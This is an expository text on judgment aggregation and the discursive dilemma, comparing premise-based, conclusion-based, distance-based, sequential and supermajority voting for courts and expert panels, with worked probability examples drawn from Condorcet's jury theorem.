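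Pettit himself redivides a question when the verdict looks wrong. In one of his cases, a convicted person deserves a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or relied on a forced confession. The votes fall as in the criminal appeal described earlier, so each ground fails. Pettit agrees that the court should still grant the retrial. He suggests that it could revise one of its votes on the grounds, treat "inadmissible evidence or forced confession" as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if all the judges reject it. These are sensible ways to avoid keeping someone in prison after a defective trial, but voting on the single question amounts to voting on the conclusion. If a court may merge its premises whenever it dislikes the result, its commitment to premise voting does little to constrain it. It needs a reason for the division that does not depend on who wins, and ideally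 it should choose the division before anyone knows the votes.

### When members dispute the connection rule

Members may also disagree about which considerations settle the question. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager, three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro's is better and Lisa prefers the rib restaurant's. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants to go to the bistro because it is nearby. If the friends first vote on whether food or convenience should decide, food wins two to one. If they then vote on which restaurant has better food, the rib restaurant wins two to one, although two of the three want to go to the bistro.

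Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should simply go to the bistro. The friends are combining preferences, and Jane doesn't have to justify hers. A panel on a factual question can't dismiss the disagreement so easily, because an expert who denies that the conclusion follows may be right.

Defenders of premise voting can reply that the connection rule is another premise, so the panel should vote on it too. If the rule passes, the panel draws the conclusion as before, and the dissenting expert has had a chance to vote against the rule.

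This can leave the panel with an absurd answer, or with none, if it rejects the rule. In elementary logic, denying "R if and only if P and Q" means that R is true exactly when "P and Q" is false. A court that rejected the rule and found no obligation would therefore have to find the defendant liable. Dietrich and Mongin prefer a stronger reading, on which the rule states what the law requires or what would follow if the facts were different. Rejecting the rule then doesn't force that verdict, but the remaining votes may not determine whether R is true.

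The other problem arises even if the rule passes. Voting on P, Q and the rule means voting on three premises, which is enough for the court to accept a conclusion that every judge rejects. Dietrich and Mongin extend the canonical theorem to this case. They show that if a procedure judges only the three premises separately, respects unanimity on the premises and the conclusion, and always gives complete and consistent results, then one member dictates the premises.

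Mongin points out that the problem disappears if the judges apply the law without voting on it. With an odd number of judges and only the two premises on the ballot, majority voting on the premises is then consistent and never overturns a unanimous view. A panel of scientists usually has no binding doctrine to apply, so it must either reach real agreement on the rule before it votes or let whoever commissioned its report impose one.

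## The case for voting on the conclusion

A panel that cannot agree on a connection rule can still answer the question it was given by voting on the conclusion. Whoever set up the panel wanted to know whether the conclusion is true, and the premises are only one way to find out. Under the conclusion-based procedure, members can reason as they like, so their votes can reflect everything they know, including what the listed premises leave out.

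A ministry might ask a panel of engineers whether a bridge is safe to reopen and tell them to check the cables and the foundations. One engineer finds both sound but has noticed cracks in the deck. If the panel votes on the listed items, her votes can only help to clear the bridge. If it votes on whether the bridge is safe, she votes no. Another engineer may know that bridges of this design tend to fail after sixty years, without knowing which part fails first. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people know that dropped objects fall and snow melts without knowing exactly why. He thinks moral and legal knowledge can be like this.

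This argument works only where the connection rule is incomplete or in dispute. If all the engineers accept that the bridge is safe if and only if the cables and foundations are sound, the one who finds both sound but votes no because of the deck contradicts herself. The same would be true of the judges in the contract case, since legal doctrine makes obligation and breach the whole test. Expert panels often have more freedom, because their premises may come from one person's written argument, and a member can reject a step but accept the conclusion on other grounds. Defenders of premise voting could add "the deck is sound" to the list, but they would have to foresee every consideration a member might raise, and a longer list makes another problem worse.

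### A verdict that no member believes

Voting on the premises can commit a panel to a claim that none of its members believes, even if no premise is missing and everyone accepts the rule. List gives an example with three members and three premises. Suppose the rule is that a health service should fund a drug if and only if the drug works, is safe and is affordable.

| | Works | Safe | Affordable | Fund it |
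|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the panel recommends the drug. But all three members think the health service should not fund it. In the contract case, judge 1 could have defended the premise-based verdict as his own opinion. Here, any member of the panel would tell the minister that the recommendation was a mistake.

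With only two premises, premise-based voting can never accept a conclusion that every member rejects. If all *n* members reject the conclusion, each must reject at least one premise, which makes at least *n* rejections. But a premise passes only if fewer than *n*/2 members reject it, so two premises that both pass have fewer than *n* rejections between them. With three premises, all three can pass even if every member rejects one, on any panel with an odd number of members and at least three of them.

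If each of three members is equally likely to accept or reject each of three premises, and all these judgments are independent, there are 512 possible sets of ballots. All three premises pass in 64 of them. A majority accepts the conclusion in only 22 of those 64, a single member accepts it in 36, and nobody does in the remaining 6. The gap is much wider for longer arguments. If eleven members each have an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting each of ten premises, all ten premises pass about 89 per cent of the time, but a majority accepts the conclusion less than one time in a thousand. About 23 per cent of the time, every premise passes and no member accepts the conclusion. Real members who doubt one step of an argument probably tend to doubt others as well, which would make these extreme results rarer.

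A defender of premise voting can reply that the agreement against the drug is weaker than it looks, because each member rejects the drug for a fault that the other two deny. If the drug is unsafe but works and is affordable, only member 3 has the correct reason for rejecting it, and the other two are right by luck. If the drug has no fault, all three are wrong. So their votes do not confirm one another as three votes for the same fault would.

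That is a good reason to trust the unanimous vote less, but it does not make the recommendation easier to publish, because people who read that the panel recommends the drug will assume that at least some of the experts favour it. Pettit's complaint that a vote on the conclusion depends on how far the majorities overlap also looks weaker here. The overlap determines how many members think the drug passes all three tests, and the minister needed to know whether the drug passes them all.

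### Agreement without shared reasons

List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, contrasts two extreme views of how much a group has to agree on. Under the minimal liberal account, the group decides collectively only on actions or policies, and members keep their reasons private. Under the comprehensive deliberative account, the group must also give reasons for its decisions and decide on those reasons collectively. Most theories of group decision-making lie between these extremes, depending on how large they make the "sphere of public reason", the range of questions on which the group needs a common view.

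The minimal account changes how one should weigh the drawbacks of conclusion voting. The impossibility theorem applies only to a group that wants views on several connected propositions. A panel with an odd number of members that votes on R alone always gets a consistent answer. It has no collective view on P or Q, but the minimal account doesn't require one.

A panel that votes on the conclusion can also vote on one premise without contradicting itself. If the three judges vote on P and R but not on Q, they find that there was an obligation and that the defendant is not liable, and these findings are consistent. Together, however, they imply that there was no breach, which two of the three judges would deny if asked. The contradiction appears only if the court also votes on Q.

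Sunstein offers a fuller defence of limited agreement. He argues that courts in divided societies depend on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. In one of his examples, people can support the same law protecting endangered species whether they believe that humans have obligations to nature, that the species keep ecosystems stable, or that an obscure plant might turn out to contain a medicine.

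Premise voting could override this agreement. Suppose three legislators each hold a different one of these views, think it sufficient reason for the law and reject the other two. If they voted on the views separately, each rationale would lose by two votes to one. If they then inferred the conclusion from these results, they would reject a law they all support. The drug case has the same structure, with yes and no exchanged.

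Sunstein's reasons for valuing such agreements are mostly practical. Judges have many cases and little time, they often lack a general theory or disagree about which one is right, and they have to go on working together. They also show respect when they avoid attacking a colleague's deepest commitments unless the case requires it. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, on why the U.S. Sentencing Commission relied on history instead of working out a rational scheme of punishments. Breyer said the commissioners couldn't work one out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare lists with friends.

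Little of this applies directly to a panel on a factual question. An engineer does not insult a colleague by doubting his view of the cables, and the panel may exist to sort out such disagreements. Sunstein's judges agree on a narrow rationale as well as a result, whereas the two judges who find the defendant not liable agree only on the result. His advice favours voting on the conclusion partly because, in his examples, the premises are grand theories and the conclusion is a particular case. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) describes people who disagree on an abstraction as moving "to a level of greater particularity". In the bridge example, the particular questions are about cables and foundations, so his advice would favour voting on the premises.

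Sunstein accepts that people sometimes agree on abstract principles while disagreeing about particular cases, as the philosopher John Rawls hoped they could. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) calls agreements on phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions, and agreements on particular doctrines and practices crucial to living under them. A panel therefore has to find out case by case where its members agree. Sunstein also deliberately leaves aside what happens when members of a court vote strategically or each want their own rationale to become law, so his theory shows why agreeing on outcomes is attractive but does not settle how a divided panel should vote.

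### What a bare verdict leaves out

Slavkovik (2016) observes in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that a court must give reasons for its verdict. Pettit argues that a verdict without reasons is a problem for people who want to contest it, and it is also a problem for anyone who wants to use it. Suppose the drug panel announces only that it voted three to nothing against funding, and the manufacturer responds by halving the price. The price mattered only to member 1, so the panel would still reject the drug by two votes to one. Neither the manufacturer nor the minister who must decide whether to reconvene the panel has any way of knowing this.

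A second objection is that verdicts on related questions can clash, as the political party's votes did. Suppose the three judges from the contract case hear two more lawsuits about the same events. In one, another party to the contract asks them to declare that it prohibited the act the plaintiff complained of. In the other, a neighbour sues for damage, and the case depends only on whether the defendant did the act. Voting on the conclusion each time, the judges grant both claims by two votes to one. The court has now ruled that the contract prohibited the act, that the defendant did it, and that he is not liable for breaking the contract. The rulings clash even though the judges never voted on premises, because the conclusions of the later lawsuits are the premises of the first. A panel that meets once to answer one question may never face this problem.

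The majority for a conclusion can also consist of people who reject one another's reasons, as in Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal. List gives an example with the same pattern of votes, in which judges must decide whether they have the authority to hear a case, and either of two grounds would be enough. If the majorities are right to reject each ground, the court has no such authority.

In the criminal appeal, it seemed right to reverse the conviction anyway. The difference probably lies in the consequences. Many people would rather order a needless retrial than keep someone in prison after an unfair trial, while few would want a court to claim powers too readily. A panel that only has to say whether something is true cannot appeal to such consequences, so it should consider why members reject one another's reasons.

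If ten inspectors each report a different serious fault in an aircraft, a premise vote would clear it for take-off, because nine of the ten deny each fault. This would be reckless if each inspector examined a different system and assumed that the other systems were fine, since the nine votes against each fault would carry no information. But if all ten examined every system carefully, nine informed inspectors disagree with each report, and the aircraft may well be sound. Voting on the conclusion is therefore most attractive when members are specialists who know different things, and least attractive when they have all studied the same evidence and read it differently.

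### Separate opinions

The complaint that a conclusion-based panel can give no reasons is weaker if its members can publish their own. Judges who agree on a result but not on the grounds can write separate opinions, and the court doesn't have to adopt any of them. In the contract case, the plaintiff could then see that new evidence of a breach might persuade judge 2, who doubts nothing else, and that one changed vote would reverse the ruling. The manufacturer would likewise learn from three short statements by the drug panel's members that a lower price is not enough. This is an intermediate position in List's contrast, because the reasons are public but the group has not decided on them collectively.

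Pettit's objection that a group outlasts its members is serious for a court, whose rulings guide judges who took no part in them. It matters much less for an expert panel that reports and then disbands. If a question does come back to the same body, separate opinions at least explain how members who were each consistent produced inconsistent verdicts, though the inconsistency remains.

Separate opinions are easier for small panels. Three judges can explain themselves in a few pages, but hardly anyone would read statements from 101 experts, so someone would have to sort the reasons and count how many members accept each one. The summary would contain the vote on every premise, and readers could see at once that those votes pointed to a different conclusion from the one the panel announced. Members who knew that someone would publish the count might also adjust their stated reasons to fit their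 verdicts.

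## The case for settling premises and conclusion together, or reporting the split

Premise-based and conclusion-based voting both determine which of a panel's majorities will be overruled before anyone knows how large those majorities are. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, finds both procedures unsatisfactory. She borrows a method that artificial intelligence researchers developed to combine conflicting databases or sensor readings. She argues that a panel can contradict itself only if its possible results include contradictory sets of answers. If it excludes those sets from the start, it can look for the consistent set closest to its members' views.

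### The nearest consistent answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies this method to the contract case. The court lists the four sets of answers that satisfy the connection rule, one for each combination of answers on P and Q. For each set, it counts how many of each judge's three answers differ from the set, a number called the Hamming distance. It then adds up the three judges' distances and adopts the set with the smallest total.

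| Answers on P, Q, R | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majorities' own answers (yes, yes, no) have a total of only 3, but they violate the connection rule, so they are not on the list. Three sets, the ballots of the three judges, tie at 4. This removes the contradiction, but the verdict now depends on how the court breaks the tie. A lottery would give the plaintiff a one-in-three chance. If the court keeps the majority's verdict in a tie, the defendant wins, but the court must still choose between finding no obligation and finding no breach. If it keeps the majorities on the premises, it is using the premise-based procedure.

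The tie arises because the judges split two to one on every question. Reversing a majority adds its margin to the total, so reversing a vote of eight to three adds five. When the majorities in a conjunctive argument contradict each other, the method therefore reverses the narrowest one. Here are two panels of eleven:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on P (yes–no) | 8–3 | 8–3 |
| Votes on Q | 6–5 | 8–3 |
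| Votes on R | 4–7 | 5–6 |
| Total for yes, yes, yes | 15 | 12 |
| Total for yes, no, no | 13 | 16 |
| Total for no, yes, no | 17 | 16 |
| Total for no, no, no | 18 | 21 |

Panel A reverses its close vote on the premise Q and rejects the conclusion R, while Panel B reverses its close vote on R and accepts it. The premise-based procedure would accept R for both panels, and the conclusion-based procedure would reject it for both.

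The method also never accepts the conclusion of a conjunctive argument if every member rejects it. In the drug case, three sets of answers again tie, but all of them reject the drug, so the tie-break only determines which fault the panel names. In a long argument, the vote against the conclusion is often the most lopsided, and the method will then usually reject the conclusion along with the premise that has the least support.

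### Does the conclusion count twice?

Judges 1 and 2 disagree about liability only because they disagree about whether there was a breach, yet the method counts two disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Duddy and Piggins, who would instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of answers into the other. For judges 1 and 2 that number is one. Summed over the three judges' ballots, the number of changes is 2 for judge 1's ballot, 3 each for those of judges 2 and 3, and 4 for "no, no, no". Judge 1's ballot now has the lowest total, so there is no tie and the defendant is liable.

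But in the contract case the corrected distance is the number of premises on which two people differ, and the majority view on each premise minimizes it, so the correction brings back the premise-based procedure. Anyone who wants neither the premises nor the conclusion to take priority has to explain why the conclusion should count as a separate question when the premises already settle it. One possible answer is that the people affected care most about the conclusion, so an error there deserves extra weight. That reason concerns consequences, and it may not apply to a panel that only has to establish facts.

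Counting the conclusion separately also makes the result depend on the ballot's wording. Suppose the court adds a fourth question, whether the plaintiff should win, which every judge treats as equivalent to R. The total for "liable" rises to 6, while the totals for judge 2's and judge 3's ballots rise only to 5. The defendant now wins because of a redundant question. A court can strike out an obvious duplicate, but questions that overlap only partly are harder to spot.

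The method also does little for an expert who disputes the connection rule. It counts her ballot even if the ballot violates the rule, but the panel cannot adopt that ballot. The engineer who finds the cables and foundations sound but thinks the bridge unsafe because of its deck votes "yes, yes, no". Her ballot is one answer away from "yes, yes, yes", "yes, no, no" and "no, yes, no", so it doesn't favour any of the three over the others.

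Endriss and colleagues prove that finding the nearest consistent set of judgments is computationally intractable in general, whereas the result of a premise-based vote is easy to calculate. This difficulty matters when a panel faces many linked questions, but hardly for a single argument. Ten necessary premises and a conclusion allow only 1,024 consistent sets, which a computer can check almost instantly.

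Other versions of the method measure closeness to the group differently. One, called minimax, minimizes the distance to the furthest member. Suppose that ten of eleven judges accept P, Q and R and one rejects all three. "Yes, yes, yes" is three answers away from the dissenter, while "yes, no, no" and "no, yes, no" are at most two away from anyone. Under minimax, the court would therefore reject a premise that ten judges accept. This may suit friends choosing a present that nobody hates, but it gives a lone dissenter far too much influence over a factual question.

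In *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) avoid arbitrary tie-breaks by letting a group leave questions undecided. Their method starts with the shares of members who accept and reject each proposition, then uses the connection rule to raise some of these shares. Since P and Q together imply R, R must have at least as much support as the less supported of the two. Likewise, not-Q must have at least as much support as the less supported of P and not-R. The group accepts a proposition if its final share is larger than its negation's. Panels A and B get the same results as before. In the contract case, all three propositions and their negations end up with two thirds, so the court leaves all three questions undecided.

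### Letting earlier votes bind later ones

Sequential voting, which the political party could have used for its budget, reverses the majority view on whichever question comes last. In the contract case, it produces one of the three sets of answers that tied above, depending on the order of the votes. The defendant is liable only if the court votes on R last, which happens in two of the six possible orders.

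*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the order in which a group votes on propositions can even override a unanimous view. In an example List adapts from Pettit, each of three members of a government wants to raise spending on two of three items: education, health care and defence. Each item has two supporters. All three members oppose a tax rise, but they agree that raising spending on all three items would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a tax rise, increase spending on education and health care, and then have to reject the defence increase. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and are then committed to the tax rise they all oppose.

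He proves that the order of voting can turn a yes into a no if and only if the group's views, taken one question at a time, are inconsistent. The result of sequential voting is therefore arbitrary in exactly the cases where a panel needs help. A better way of counting the votes on each question cannot remove the problem. The impossibility theorem implies that, if members count equally and may hold any consistent views, no such way always answers every question and gives the same answers in every order.

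List defends letting earlier decisions bind later ones on the grounds that their order may reflect more than timing. Courts follow precedent because the law requires it, governments lose credibility when they break commitments, and some decisions are hard to undo. The order can also represent priority in reasoning, with the weightier or better-established propositions first. None of these reasons applies to an expert panel whose chair put the questions in an arbitrary order. Such a panel could instead collect all the votes and then accept the propositions in order of majority size, skipping any that conflict with those already accepted. Panel A would then accept P, then not-R, and therefore reject Q. This result is also the nearest consistent answer.

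### Demanding more than a majority

A panel can avoid reversing any majority if it refuses to treat a narrow one as a decision. For an argument with *m* necessary premises, the threshold that rules out contradictions is more than *m*/(*m* + 1) of the votes:

| Premises | Required share | Votes needed out of 9 | Votes needed out of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 67% | 7 | 68 |
| 3 | More than 75% | 7 | 76 |
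| 5 | More than 83% | 8 | 85 |
| 10 | More than 91% | 9 | 92 |

The share must exceed the threshold, because a share exactly equal to it can still produce a contradiction. Suppose four members vote on three premises. Three of them each reject a different premise, and therefore the conclusion, while the fourth accepts everything. Each premise then gets three of the four votes, and so does rejecting the conclusion. When an argument has many premises, a small panel can settle only the questions on which everyone agrees. With ten premises, this is true of any panel of eleven or fewer.

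A supermajority threshold can leave the panel without a judgment, sometimes even when there is no conflict to avoid. Suppose 60 of 101 experts accept both premises of a two-premise argument and the other 41 reject both. The majorities are consistent, and most of the panel agrees on every point, but no proposition reaches the required 68 votes. Cariani (2015), in *Local Supermajorities*, studies rules whose threshold depends partly on the opinions that members actually hold. These rules satisfy a condition he calls block preservation, under which the group adopts any set of judgments that a majority accepts as a whole. The panel would then adopt the judgments of the 60 experts.

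The threshold can also differ between propositions, and *Judgment aggregation by quota rules* (2007), by Dietrich and List, examines such rules. A panel with an odd number of members can decide the conclusion by simple majority and still avoid contradiction if its threshold for the premises is high enough that, whenever they all pass, a majority must also support the conclusion. With two premises, each needs more than 75 per cent support. This is in effect a conclusion-based procedure that always reaches a verdict and lets the panel publish the premises that have overwhelming support.

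A panel that insists on accepting whatever follows from its decisions, even when the votes on it fell short, has very few voting rules to choose from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when a group may leave questions open, any rule that treats each proposition separately and respects unanimity lets a subset of the members decide. If that subset is the whole panel, the group accepts only what everyone accepts.

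### Publishing the split

An advisory panel, unlike a court, does not have to resolve the conflict. It can publish the vote on each premise and on the conclusion, state the connection rule, and point out that the majority votes contradict it.

With two premises and an agreed rule, these totals show how many members hold each combination of views, because the vote for R is the number who accept both premises. If a panel of 101 reports 67 votes for P, 67 for Q and 34 for R, a reader can work out that 33 members accept only P, 33 accept only Q, and one accepts neither. With three premises there are eight consistent combinations and only four totals, so a reader can no longer work out how many members hold each one. A panel that votes on a longer argument should therefore publish its ballots, with names removed if necessary. If members dispute the connection rule, the panel should publish their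 votes on that too.

Like separate opinions, ballots would show the minister in the drug case which fault each expert objects to. She can also consider how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the panel may have had no mandate to do.

But she still has to decide whether to fund the drug, with less expertise than the people who could not agree. She also has the power that would otherwise have belonged to whoever chose the panel's procedure. Depending on whether she wants the drug, she can announce that experts found it effective, safe and affordable, or that they unanimously opposed it. Both statements are accurate, but most people will hear only the one she chooses.

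Whoever sets up the panel can limit this freedom by stating beforehand how the minister should treat a split, for instance by requiring her to follow the vote on the conclusion unless she gives reasons not to. The panel can also narrow the choice by publishing the nearest consistent sets of answers alongside the votes. In the drug case, the minister would see that all three sets reject funding and differ only in the reason.

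Pettit complains that a group without reasons leaves people nothing to challenge. This is less damaging to an advisory panel that reports a split, since the panel has not claimed a collective view. The duty to give reasons passes to the minister, and anyone who disagrees with her decision can use the published votes to dispute her reasons.

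## Which rule reaches the right answer more often

A minister who receives a split report has to decide which of the panel's majorities to believe. If the question has a correct answer, she can ask which kind of majority is right more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures on this basis in *Democracy and Argument*, and List extends the comparison to very large panels and longer arguments.

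They start from the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number *n* of voters judge whether a claim is true. Each has the same chance *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and one voter's mistakes are unrelated to another's. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. That chance is

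$$M = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

Bovens and Rabinowicz apply the theorem to a university department that votes on whether a colleague should get tenure. The candidate deserves it if and only if her teaching is good enough (P) and her research is good enough (Q). Every member has the same competence *p*, above one half, on both premises. Mistakes are independent between premises and between members. Members vote honestly and draw the conclusion that follows from their own views.

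### Right for the right reasons

A panel can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. If the candidate teaches well but her research is weak, the department should turn her down. If it does so because it thinks her research is excellent and her teaching is poor, its verdict is correct but it is wrong about both premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore measure how often the panel's verdict is correct and how often it is correct for the right reasons, with no mistake on either premise.

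Premise voting never does worse on the second measure. A conclusion vote succeeds on this measure only if a majority of members are each right about both teaching and research, and that same majority would also decide both premise votes correctly. Premise voting can succeed even without such a majority, because one majority can be right about teaching and a different one about research.

This measure favours premise voting almost by design. A panel that votes on the premises gets credit for two correct majorities even if hardly any member was right on both points, while a panel that votes on the conclusion gets credit only if most members were. The measure's importance depends on the panel's purpose. List connects it with lawyers and deliberative democrats, who want public reasons for a decision, and thinks that people who care only about outcomes will prefer to count correct verdicts. Bovens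 and Rabinowicz add that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method. On that view, even someone who wants the panel to have knowledge might choose conclusion voting wherever it gets more verdicts right.

When a conclusion requires two premises to be true, which rule is more often correct depends on whether they both are. Premise voting accepts the conclusion whenever conclusion voting does, and sometimes when conclusion voting rejects it. If both premises are true, these extra acceptances are correct, so premise voting does at least as well. If either premise is false, they are mistakes, so conclusion voting does at least as well.

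Miyashita (2017), in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises*, makes the same point with a criminal court that must establish several facts before it convicts. Premise voting is better at avoiding false acquittals, and conclusion voting at avoiding false convictions. He proves this without assuming anything about how competent the members are or whether their mistakes are related. He also shows that, under majority voting, one procedure is consistently better at avoiding a given type of error only when the argument is conjunctive or disjunctive. Suppose a proposal should pass if it meets at least two of three criteria. Three of five voters each think it meets a different pair, and the other two think it meets none. Each criterion gets two votes out of five, so premise voting rejects the proposal, while conclusion voting accepts it by three to two. If every voter held the opposite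 view on every criterion, premise voting would accept the proposal and conclusion voting would reject it.

### A panel of three in numbers

If three members decide on the candidate and each is right about each premise 60 per cent of the time, a majority is right on any one premise with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648.

If the candidate deserves tenure, premise voting grants it only when both majorities are right, which happens with probability 0.648², or 42 per cent. Under conclusion voting, a member votes yes only if they judge both premises correctly, which has probability 0.36. The chance that at least two of the three members do so is 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 + 0.36³, or 30 per cent. Premise voting is therefore more likely to grant this candidate tenure, though both procedures usually deny it.

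If she teaches well but her research is weak, premise voting wrongly grants tenure when the majority is right about her teaching and wrong about her research. The probability of this is 0.648 × 0.352, or 23 per cent, so the panel reaches the right decision 77 per cent of the time. Those 77 per cent include only 42 in which it is right about both premises. In another 23 it is right about her research but wrong about her teaching, and in the remaining 12 it is wrong about both. Under conclusion voting, a member wrongly votes yes with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and at least two of the three do so 15 per cent of the time, so the panel is right 85 per cent of the time.

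| | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, both premises true | 42% | 30% |
| Correct verdict, one premise true | 77% | 85% |
| Correct verdict, neither premise true | 88% | 93% |
| Correct for the right reasons, in all three cases | 42% | 30% |

Which procedure is more accurate overall depends on how often candidates deserve tenure. Suppose that each premise is true half the time and that the two are independent, so one candidate in four deserves it. Premise voting is then right 71 per cent of the time and conclusion voting 73 per cent. With three members of this quality, neither procedure is as accurate as rejecting every candidate without a vote, which would be right 75 per cent of the time.

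Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion voting tends to be more accurate when the panel is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are usually false. This is because a panel can reach a correct verdict by mistake only when the conclusion is false, and such lucky verdicts are more common under conclusion voting. The following table holds competence at 60 per cent and varies the panel size. Its last column shows the prior probability that each premise must exceed for premise voting to be more accurate overall.

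| Members | True conclusion: premise voting right | True conclusion: conclusion voting right | One false premise: premise voting right | One false premise: conclusion voting right | Premise voting is better overall if each premise's chance of being true exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 30% | 77% | 85% | 62% |
| 11 | 57% | 17% | 81% | 97% | 48% |
| 101 | 96% | 0.2% | 98% | nearly 100% | 5% |

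As the panel grows, premise voting becomes more accurate whether the conclusion is true or false, while conclusion voting gets worse at recognizing a true conclusion. With 101 members, conclusion voting rejects almost all candidates, including deserving ones.

### How competent members have to be

Conclusion voting breaks down for the reason that List gave for the conflict itself. A member with competence *p* accepts a true two-premise conclusion only with probability *p*², so a large panel that votes on the conclusion recognizes a true one only if

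$$p^2 > \tfrac12, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \sqrt{\tfrac12} \approx 0.71.$$

Premise voting needs only *p* above one half, because the jury theorem applies to each premise separately.

List calculates what happens as panels grow without bound. If competence is between 0.5 and 0.71, the chance that conclusion voting accepts a true conclusion falls to zero. The chance that it rejects a false conclusion approaches certainty, and does so faster than under premise voting, but the chance that it rejects it for the right reasons still falls to zero. Above 0.71, the chances of being right and of being right for the right reasons approach certainty under both procedures.

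Competence need not be equal on the two premises, because what matters is the product. A member who is right 95 per cent of the time about teaching needs only about 53 per cent on research. For *k* premises with equal competence, the condition becomes *p* > (1/2)^(1/*k*), which rises quickly:

| Premises | Competence needed for conclusion voting | Competence needed for premise voting |
|---|---|---|
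| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Suppose that eleven experts judge an argument with six premises, as many as the AI catastrophe argument discussed later has, and that each expert is right about each premise 80 per cent of the time, which would be a good record on disputed questions. If the conclusion is true, premise voting accepts it 93 per cent of the time and conclusion voting only 4 per cent. If one premise is false, premise voting is right 99 per cent of the time and conclusion voting practically always. Conclusion voting is almost certain to reject the conclusion in either case, so a rejection is hardly any evidence about whether the conclusion is true.

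Premise voting has a similar weakness in small panels. It reaches a true conclusion with six premises only if the majority is right on all six, and eleven experts with a competence of 60 per cent do this only 18 per cent of the time. If each of two premises is true half the time, premise voting gives the correct verdict with probability (1 + *M*²)/2. This exceeds the 75 per cent that a department would get by always saying no only if *M* is above the square root of one half, about 0.71. Premise voting therefore requires of the majority the competence that conclusion voting requires of each member, and a panel of seven reaches that level when its members' competence is 60 per cent.

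All these figures assume that a member's view of the conclusion comes only from their views on the listed premises. The engineer who knows that bridges of a certain design fail after sixty years is an exception, because her evidence bears directly on the conclusion. If most members had evidence like hers, each could be right about the conclusion more than half the time, as Dietrich and List assume in their 2026 accuracy theorems, and a large panel could safely vote on it. But members may also depart from the agreed test, and a conclusion vote would hide this. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention colleagues who consider only a candidate's research or add private criteria.

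How a panel divides the question could decide the contract case, and it also affects accuracy. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a conclusion that requires both "A or B" and "C or D". A panel might reject all four simple claims by majority but accept both compound ones. The jury theorem supports voting at whichever level members can judge better than chance, so applying it requires knowing which level that is.

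### Giving the conclusion some weight

Pigozzi's method picks the consistent set of answers nearest to the members' ballots. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, place it on a scale between premise voting and conclusion voting by letting the conclusion count *t* times as much as a premise. With *t* = 0 the method is premise voting, with *t* = 1 it is Pigozzi's original version, and as *t* grows without limit it becomes conclusion voting.

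For a conjunctive argument, the method accepts the conclusion only if, for every premise, the margin in favour of the premise plus *t* times the margin in favour of the conclusion is positive. In a large panel with a true two-premise conclusion, a share *p* accepts each premise and a share *p*² accepts the conclusion. The condition becomes

$$(2p - 1) + t\,(2p^2 - 1) > 0.$$

With *t* = 1 this reduces to *p* + *p*² > 1, so members need a competence above 0.618. At 60 per cent, a majority supports each premise by 20 points and opposes the conclusion by 28, so the panel wrongly overturns a premise. At 65 per cent, the margins are 30 and about 16 points, so the panel accepts the conclusion. Hartmann and colleagues state their thresholds for any number of premises but calculate them with *p*², so the figures are correct only for two premises. With six, the condition becomes *p* + *p*⁶ > 1, which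 requires a competence of about 0.78. This is well below the 0.89 that conclusion voting requires, but far above one half.

They also compare these methods with the best an outsider could do. A mayor, for example, might know how competent her advisory board's members are and how likely each premise was before they voted. She could then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how likely the conclusion is given all the ballots. With eleven members, two premises and a 70 per cent prior chance for each premise, premise voting is almost as accurate as she is, although it uses none of her extra information.

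In practice the mayor would have to guess how competent the members are. Hartmann and colleagues find that guessing too high does little harm, because she then follows the majorities on the premises. Guessing too low makes her verdicts unreliable, because she overrides good advice with her own prior opinion. They suggest this may explain why people accept reports from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change almost without question. But the calculation assumes that the members make their mistakes independently. If they share a mistake, a mayor who overrates them adopts it too.

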